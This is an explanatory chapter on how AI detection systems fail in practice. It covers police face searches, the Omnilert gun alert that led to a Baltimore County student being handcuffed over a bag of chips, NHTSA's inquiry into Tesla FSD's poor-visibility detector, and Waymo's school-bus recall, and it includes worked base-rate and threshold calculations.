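Police value face searches because they often have no other lead. In 2019, New York City's police received 9,850 requests for searches and reported 2,510 possible matches, including leads in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These figures count possible matches, not convictions, so they don't measure how often the software was right. The department used to say it knew of no false arrests in the city that resulted from a match. In April 2025 its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who is now listed in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*.

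Supporters can also point out that known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, but dividing one by the other does not give a usable error rate. Clearview told the BBC in 2023 that US police had used its system nearly a million times. Only a minority of searches lead to an arrest, and wrongly arrested people who plead guilty or never learn about the search do not appear in any count.

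Comparisons between cities provide better evidence. Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. After police adopted face recognition, rates of homicide and serious violence fell relative to cities that had not yet adopted it, and racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes did not grow. Face searches may not account for the whole decline, because a department that buys the software may also change its other methods at the same time.

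London's Metropolitan Police publish unusually complete figures for live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In the year to September 2025, they reported 962 arrests and 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. The conditions are much easier than in the American cases. The list holds thousands of people instead of millions, officers position the cameras to get clear pictures, and they can ask the person for identification on the spot. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with the differences that NIST found.

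A face search can also clear someone. Prosecutors in Fort Myers charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a 2017 crash that killed his friend. Conlyn said he had been the passenger. A police body camera had filmed the stranger who pulled him from the wreck, but nobody had written down the man's name. Conlyn's lawyers used Clearview to find him. He confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The lawyers could check the match by asking the man whether he had been at the crash.

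## A school gun detector that flagged a bag of chips

Police made the wrongful arrests after face searches because nobody had caught the false match. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, staff recognised a gun detection system's mistake within two minutes, but police still arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen. The system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, had raised an alert on 20 October 2025 while he was holding a bag of Doritos.

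Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published its findings on the incident that November. A year later, Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The court has not yet ruled on their claims.

### From a camera frame to an alert

Omnilert's Gun Detect software runs on a school's existing security cameras. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported that Baltimore County would install it on 7,000 cameras, the largest deployment of its kind in the country. The inspector general later counted 9,500 cameras. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news site, the district pays $2.6 million for a three-year contract.

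The software is an object detector. It searches each frame for people and the objects around them, and estimates how likely an object is to be a gun. Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?* that if the estimate reaches a threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image and either dismiss it or forward it to the school system. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel the alert, and notify the police only if they validate it.

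A gun usually takes up very little of the picture. If a camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and covers a scene 20 metres across, each metre gets 96 pixels, so a 20-centimetre handgun is about 19 pixels long. A hand may hide half of that. With so little detail, the position of the hand and the glint of the object can affect the detector's result as much as the object's outline does.

### The evening of 20 October 2025

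The four teenagers were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. The lawsuit alleges that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90% and that the company's reviewers missed the mistake. The inspector general found that the bag alone had not triggered the alert. Allen was holding an item that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. A company spokesperson also blamed the way the bag was lit. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

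Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

The principal had also received the alert, as a text message with a link to the video. By the inspector general's account, the principal opened the video, paused it and enlarged the image, but did not notice that a cancellation had arrived. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police precinct.

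The first police officer arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. In *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen told WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), citing the lawsuit, reports that officers handcuffed all four teenagers, searched them and the other three boys' backpacks, and found no weapons. It also quotes one officer as saying, "It's the Omnilert."

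The principal learned of the cancellation only after speaking to police, who said they had already cleared the school grounds.

### Why nearly every alert is false

When guns are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose a system checks one frame per second from each of 7,000 cameras and sends staff one false alert per 1,000 camera-days, or about one per 86 million frames. Staff would still receive seven false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year.

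Now suppose that a real gun comes into view four times a year and the system catches three of them. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{3}{3 + 2{,}555} \approx 0.0012$$

or about one in 850. Cutting false alerts by a factor of ten would still leave 256 a year, and only about 1% of alerts would be real.

Matthews reports that the inspector general found Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures apply to the same flags, then out of every 10,000 flags, 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police.

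The Banner reports that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even 2,000 over two years would be almost three a day. At that volume, the software would have flagged about 50,000 objects, nearly 70 a day, before the company's review. The hypothetical rate of seven false alerts a day is therefore plausible, though it is not an estimate for this district.

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County were false positives, which goes further than the inspector general's finding. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that didn't require the police was not always a recognition error. For the same reason, the finding doesn't show how many of the remaining alerts involved real guns.

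These proportions make the alleged 90% score hard to interpret. Like the pneumonia scores at a hospital with fewer sick patients, it may be far too high where guns are rare. Suppose a developer calibrates the software on images of which half show a gun. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. If only one in 1,000 gun-like objects at the school is a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. Nobody has shown how Omnilert calibrates its score, so this calculation doesn't show what went wrong at Kenwood. But a principal or police officer who saw "90%" would need to know how often alerts with that score had been right in the district's schools.

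### Where the error could have stopped

Two separate failures occurred that evening. First, the software made a recognition error that, if the lawsuit is right, the company's reviewers did not catch. The district's reviewers corrected it within two minutes. Second, their correction did not reach the people who acted on the alert.

Better recognition would help with the first problem. Omnilert could collect images of phones, wallets and snack bags held at hip level, measure how often the software mistakes them for guns, and retrain it if necessary. One incident is not enough to show that the software is prone to errors on shiny objects held this way. The alert also came after sunset, so artificial light may have contributed to the error.

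Even much better software would raise some false alerts, so the district also needed a reliable way to cancel them. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. Most of them had no part in deciding whether it was real. The district says it sends notifications to other staff only "for awareness purposes".

Each additional recipient of an alert is another person who might miss its cancellation. If 12 people received each alert for information only, and each had only a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking the cancellation and calling the police, about one false alert in 830 would lead to a needless call. With seven false alerts a day, there would be about three needless calls a year.

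The cancellation came to the principal's phone as a text message, which the inspector general said a user could overlook while zooming in on the student's hand. The screenshot of the alert that the principal allegedly sent would have made the problem worse, because a screenshot does not update when someone cancels the alert.

The resource officer could have asked the district's safety office whether the alert was still active, and so could the precinct before sending officers. A police representative had helped cancel it 11 minutes before the principal called, so someone in the police department already knew there was no threat. The officers who drove to the school did not know this because the report they received, of a person with a weapon, left out both the doubt in the original alert and the decision to cancel it.

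*Omnilert*, by the four teenagers' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. These safeguards are more direct than asking people to check their phones, and at Kenwood they would probably have stopped the police response even if the principal had made the same call. The lawyers also recommend telling officers when a call began with an AI alert.

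The district could also wait to notify everyone else until its reviewers have decided. This would have prevented the Kenwood stop, since the principal would never have received the alert. But if the gun were real, the principal would lose a minute or two in which to lock the doors. As a compromise, the district could alert the principal immediately but leave calls to the police to the reviewers, unless the principal has seen or heard something that suggests a real threat.

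### What the inspector general found and the district changed

District officials told the inspector general's investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance records. The Banner reports that the investigators found only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training.

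Under the rules, safety staff were responsible for validating or cancelling alerts, and administrators were expected to work with them directly. But the inspector general found procedural weaknesses that allowed cancelled alerts to reach the police as active threats. WMAR also reports the finding that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved.

Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the lawsuit's claim that officials used the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This claim seems too strong, because the district had a review procedure that produced the right decision. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that the district had no dependable way to make others follow that decision.

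The inspector general found no evidence of racial bias in the software, reportedly because it looks at moving objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. This is good evidence that nobody designed the system to single out Black students, but it does not rule out unequal error rates. For example, an object may stand out less against some skin tones, or cameras at some schools may have worse lighting. To check, investigators would need to compare false alerts between groups of students who spend similar amounts of time in front of similar cameras.

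Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part. He also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white. That question concerns the principal's decision, so examining the software's design cannot answer it.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees the same information, and that school executives and police train on the alert procedures twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. By late November 2025, it had retrained all its administrators, and police had reminded school resource officers of the procedures for after-school hours. Administrators with concerns about an alert must now contact one of two executive directors.

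Retraining should make another mistaken call less likely, but people would still have to remember a procedure under pressure. The app and a shorter list of recipients would reduce how much depends on their memory. The lawsuit seeks a court order barring the district from using Gun Detect or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

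The inspector general's percentages are useful, but another district couldn't use them as a false alarm rate to compare products. It would need the number of false alerts per camera per day, before and after human review, and the number of real guns each system detected and missed. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that schools publicly report errors and outcomes.

### The defence and the detection of real guns

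GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the district's use of the system three days after the incident. School officials said the system had worked as intended. Omnilert also maintains that its software worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review.

This defence is reasonable for the first few minutes of the incident. A system meant to catch guns early has to send people some doubtful images, and the district's reviewers made the right decision at Kenwood. But a school buys the notifications along with the detector. If the design makes a cancellation easy to overlook, software that works as intended can still contribute to an armed response to a harmless object.

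The benefits are harder to assess. Councilman Julian Jones, who had called for a review of the system, said the district and police had shown him cases in which it "helped prevent bad outcomes". The joint statement gives no details, so it is unclear whether any of the cases involved a real gun.

Omnilert's software has also missed a real gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old with a handgun killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The system was running but raised no alert before the shooting. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. At three times the distance, the 19-pixel handgun in the earlier example would be about six pixels long.

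HackSignal's *AI Gun Detection System Fails During Critical School Shooting in Nashville* reports that the system did raise alerts when police officers arrived with their guns, which was too late to help. HackSignal is only a news summary site, but if its report is right, the system could recognise a real gun at the school when the view was good enough.

In May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He claims that Omnilert advertised "unparalleled reliability" but did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. The court has not established whether this is true. A school that knew these limits could move cameras closer to its entrances, or test them with a replica gun at different distances and times of day.

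## Tesla's system for detecting when its cameras cannot see

A car's cameras have to work in conditions such as low sun, fog and dust. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives the car using cameras alone, but the driver remains responsible and must take over when necessary. Drivers can do that in time only if they know the cameras have stopped working well, so Tesla added software to detect this and alert them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating crashes in which the alert came too late or not at all.

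### Why the cameras need a second system

An object detector that finds nothing ahead gives the same output whether the road is clear or glare has hidden a truck. Its confidence scores don't help distinguish the two cases, because it scores only the objects it has found.

Glare and fog remove information in different ways. Direct sun can saturate part of a camera's sensor, so that every pixel there has the maximum brightness and no outline remains. Fog scatters light, and the contrast of an object falls exponentially with its distance $d$:

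$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $C_0$ is the contrast in clear air, and $\beta$ is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about $3/\beta$. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 20 metres ahead keeps 55% of its contrast, but a car 80 metres ahead keeps only 9%. Nearby lane markings can therefore look fine in an image where a stopped vehicle further ahead has almost vanished. A check of the image's overall sharpness could easily miss this.

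Radar provides a second measurement that works in fog, dust and sun glare because it uses radio waves instead of light. If the radar detects a large object where the cameras show nothing, one of them must be wrong, and the car can slow down or alert the driver. Without radar, the software has to judge from the images alone whether they are poor.

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it was removing the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). As it began removing the radar, Tesla developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

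Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that contradictions between sensors confuse a car and are more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-written summary of public information, gives this as his reason for using cameras alone. A car that acts on a false radar echo may brake for no reason, but a contradiction is also evidence that something is wrong, even if the software can't tell which sensor is right. 快科技 cites earlier reports that Tesla's engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. He reportedly conceded later, in private messages, that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no satisfactory radar was available.

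### Nine crashes with late or missing alerts

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) opened the investigation, numbered PE24031, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA first examined whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, and later narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect it and warn the driver. The narrower question suits a driver-assistance system, which doesn't have to drive well in fog if it hands control to the driver in time.

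On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed PE24031 and opened a more thorough engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million cars. It explained the decision in two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

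Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed additional crashes. In each, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The degradation detector thus failed when the driver needed it, which is unsurprising if it depends on the same poor images as the object detector.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. The timing suggests that the report prompted the update. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

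Tesla estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This doesn't mean that it would have prevented them, because an earlier alert can still come too late. The estimate also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. Three out of nine isn't a detection rate, since all nine are cases in which the existing software had failed. Even as a sample of such cases, it is compatible with the update affecting anywhere from 7% to 70% of them. NHTSA is concerned about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated".

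Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency was also examining six more recent incidents. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had submitted some crash reports late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

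Most failures of the detector probably cause no crash, because the road is clear or the driver is paying attention. To count these failures, Tesla would have to label the drives where visibility was poor and check whether the software detected it.

### What NHTSA wants to know about the detector

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026). It asked for details of the training, validation and test data for two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which implies that the degradation detector is a trained classifier. The requests also make a good checklist for judging any failure detector.

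| What NHTSA requests from Tesla | What the answer would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives | How many hazards the detector misses, and how many alerts are false |
| The confidence threshold, with the reasons for any change | Whether Tesla reduced false alarms by accepting more misses |
| The number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data, with ten random examples for each condition that triggers the detector | Whether the software had enough correctly labelled examples to learn from |
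| The time from an obstruction coming into view to its detection, the alert and the handover | Whether a driver can react |
| The distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare | How much performance FSD loses before an alert |
| Conditions that the detector cannot recognise | When drivers have to judge visibility for themselves |
| Monthly mileage in each driving mode | How common crashes are for the distance driven |

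NHTSA also wants to know what Tesla means by "regressions", a measure that appears often in the company's internal documents. Engineers normally use the word for something that worked before an update and fails after it. Retesting old error slices before a release is meant to catch these failures.

The first request in the table is for four counts because accuracy alone would hide the misses. Suppose drivers use FSD for 100,000 minutes, and glare or fog warrants an alert in 1,000 of them. A detector that never gives an alert would be right 99% of the time. The next table uses invented figures to compare two thresholds for a more useful detector.

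| Threshold | Hazardous minutes detected | Hazardous minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 99 | 88% |

Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but triples the number of missed hazards. The high threshold can still be safer if frequent false alarms lead drivers to ignore alerts. For example, if drivers act on 95% of alerts when most are real but only 70% when half are false, they respond to 665 hazards with the high threshold and 630 with the low one. False alarms can also be dangerous if the car brakes sharply with another vehicle close behind.

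NHTSA therefore asks about every update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections or unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and how each one changed the number of missed hazards. A developer can reduce either false detections or missed hazards just by moving the detection threshold, so both counts are needed to tell whether the detector has improved.

Timing matters more here than for the failure detectors described earlier, which pass a doubtful image to a person who can study it. At 70 mph a car travels about 31 metres per second. If the driver takes $t_r$ seconds to start braking and then slows at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$, the stopping distance is

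$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, this gives $47 + 70 = 117$ metres. At its initial speed, the car would cover that distance in 3.7 seconds, so to stop for a stationary vehicle, the driver needs an alert at least that long before the car would hit it. One second after the alert, the driver has not yet touched the brake. A driver who has been looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react needs the alert 4.7 seconds ahead. Steering around the obstacle may take less time, if there is room.

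In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, those 117 metres are further than the driver can see. An alert issued only when an obstacle appears would come too late, so the detector has to respond to the fog itself. A count of true positives must also include only detections made before a set deadline. Otherwise, a detector that recognised every patch of glare half a second before impact would have no misses.

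NHTSA includes a crash in its inquiry if FSD was on at any point in the 15 seconds before it, so a crash still counts if FSD handed control to the driver just before impact.

### What the driver sees, hears and believes

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain the change and provide any tests of how it affected drivers. Drivers can notice a silent alert only by looking at the screen, and they have good reason to keep their eyes on the road when glare makes it hard to see.

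The change could be justified if the alert often appears when visibility is only slightly reduced, because a red warning with a chime overstates that danger and may teach drivers to ignore it. Tesla would then need a more urgent alert for severe conditions. NHTSA has not shown that the change contributed to any of the nine crashes, and the change cannot explain the fatal one, which happened the year before.

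Drivers can see fog and glare, but they can't tell how much either affects the cameras. Someone in sunglasses may see the road clearly while the sun saturates a camera. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which is highly critical of the company, describes condensation inside the camera housing that drivers would notice only by looking at the camera feeds. Without an alert, a driver has almost no chance of noticing it.

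Experience is also a poor guide. Suppose the system fails on one in 1,000 drives into low sun. After 500 such drives, a driver still has about a 60% chance of never having seen it fail. A driver who has seen no failures would reasonably conclude that the system copes with glare.

In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA wrote that drivers in the four original crashes may not have known they were responsible for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. In the second letter, it asked Tesla how closely owners' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility, and what research supports the answer.

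The second letter also lists 15 public statements and videos. Tesla wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When another user asked about texting while FSD was driving, he answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You", with a footnote in smaller print that active supervision is required.

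NHTSA asks whether each example is accurate and whether it implies more automation than the system has. These questions are not findings, and NHTSA has published no evidence that the drivers who crashed had seen the statements. But the statements are a poor basis for calibrated trust, because drivers should trust the system less in fog. A driver who believes that FSD works in all conditions has less reason to act on a silent yellow message.

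### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla says that FSD handles most of the driving but that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*. This implies that a driver who meets fog or glare should take over without waiting for an alert. The rule is sensible, but even radiologists with years of training often fail to overrule software, and a driver may have only seconds to do so.

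On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla also said that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the software reads the sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. This could preserve detail that ordinary processing discards in very bright or dark areas, but it could not recover an outline from saturated pixels or from light that fog has scattered. NHTSA has requested the test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and Tesla's assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

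试驾备忘录 reports that FSD version 15, released in November 2026, improved how the car adjusts its speed in bad weather. Slowing down helps because it shortens the stopping distance. If visibility is 50 metres, the driver in the earlier example must be going slower than about 40 mph to stop in time. But the car slows for fog only if the software has detected the fog.

In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had supplied during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public.

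Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer or risk fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. It can ask NHTSA to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential, so the counts and thresholds may never become public. No reply, recall or closure of the case appears to have been published by early December 2026, when 试驾备忘录 still treated the inquiry as open. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

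### Checking a repair: Waymo and the school buses

If NHTSA pushes for a recall of FSD, the remedy may well be another software update, and someone will have to check that it works. NHTSA is already checking whether an update works at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, whose cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release that most of its cars received in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the software treated them as being in its way. By this account, the software detected the bus but made the wrong decision about it.

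Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, in December. It considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that by then Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, at least five of them after 17 November.

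On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had counted happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

That majority is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 10 buses in 10,000 encounters before the fix and 15 in 60,000 encounters afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the rate fell by three-quarters.

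Showing that a rare error has become even rarer takes a lot of driving. If a car illegally passes a bus with probability $p$ at each encounter, the chance of no illegal passes in $n$ independent encounters is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass.

The incidents also need to be sorted by cause, because a repair can fix one fault and leave another in place. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes such a case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.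 Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The November update may have worked as intended in that incident. Preventing another one might require better training or a clearer video feed for remote workers, or a rule that the car stays put if its sensors still detect a stop arm. Waymo said its car could not see the lights or the stop sign in the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open its first investigation, so the cause may have been a blocked view. The public record does not show whether a recognition error caused any of the incidents, and NHTSA has yet to determine why the later ones happened.

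Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) and St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations miss some incidents, including the first known case of the original fault, which Waymo found through its own monitoring. The number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix, would be better evidence. Outsiders cannot calculate it because NHTSA has marked even the total number of incidents as confidential.
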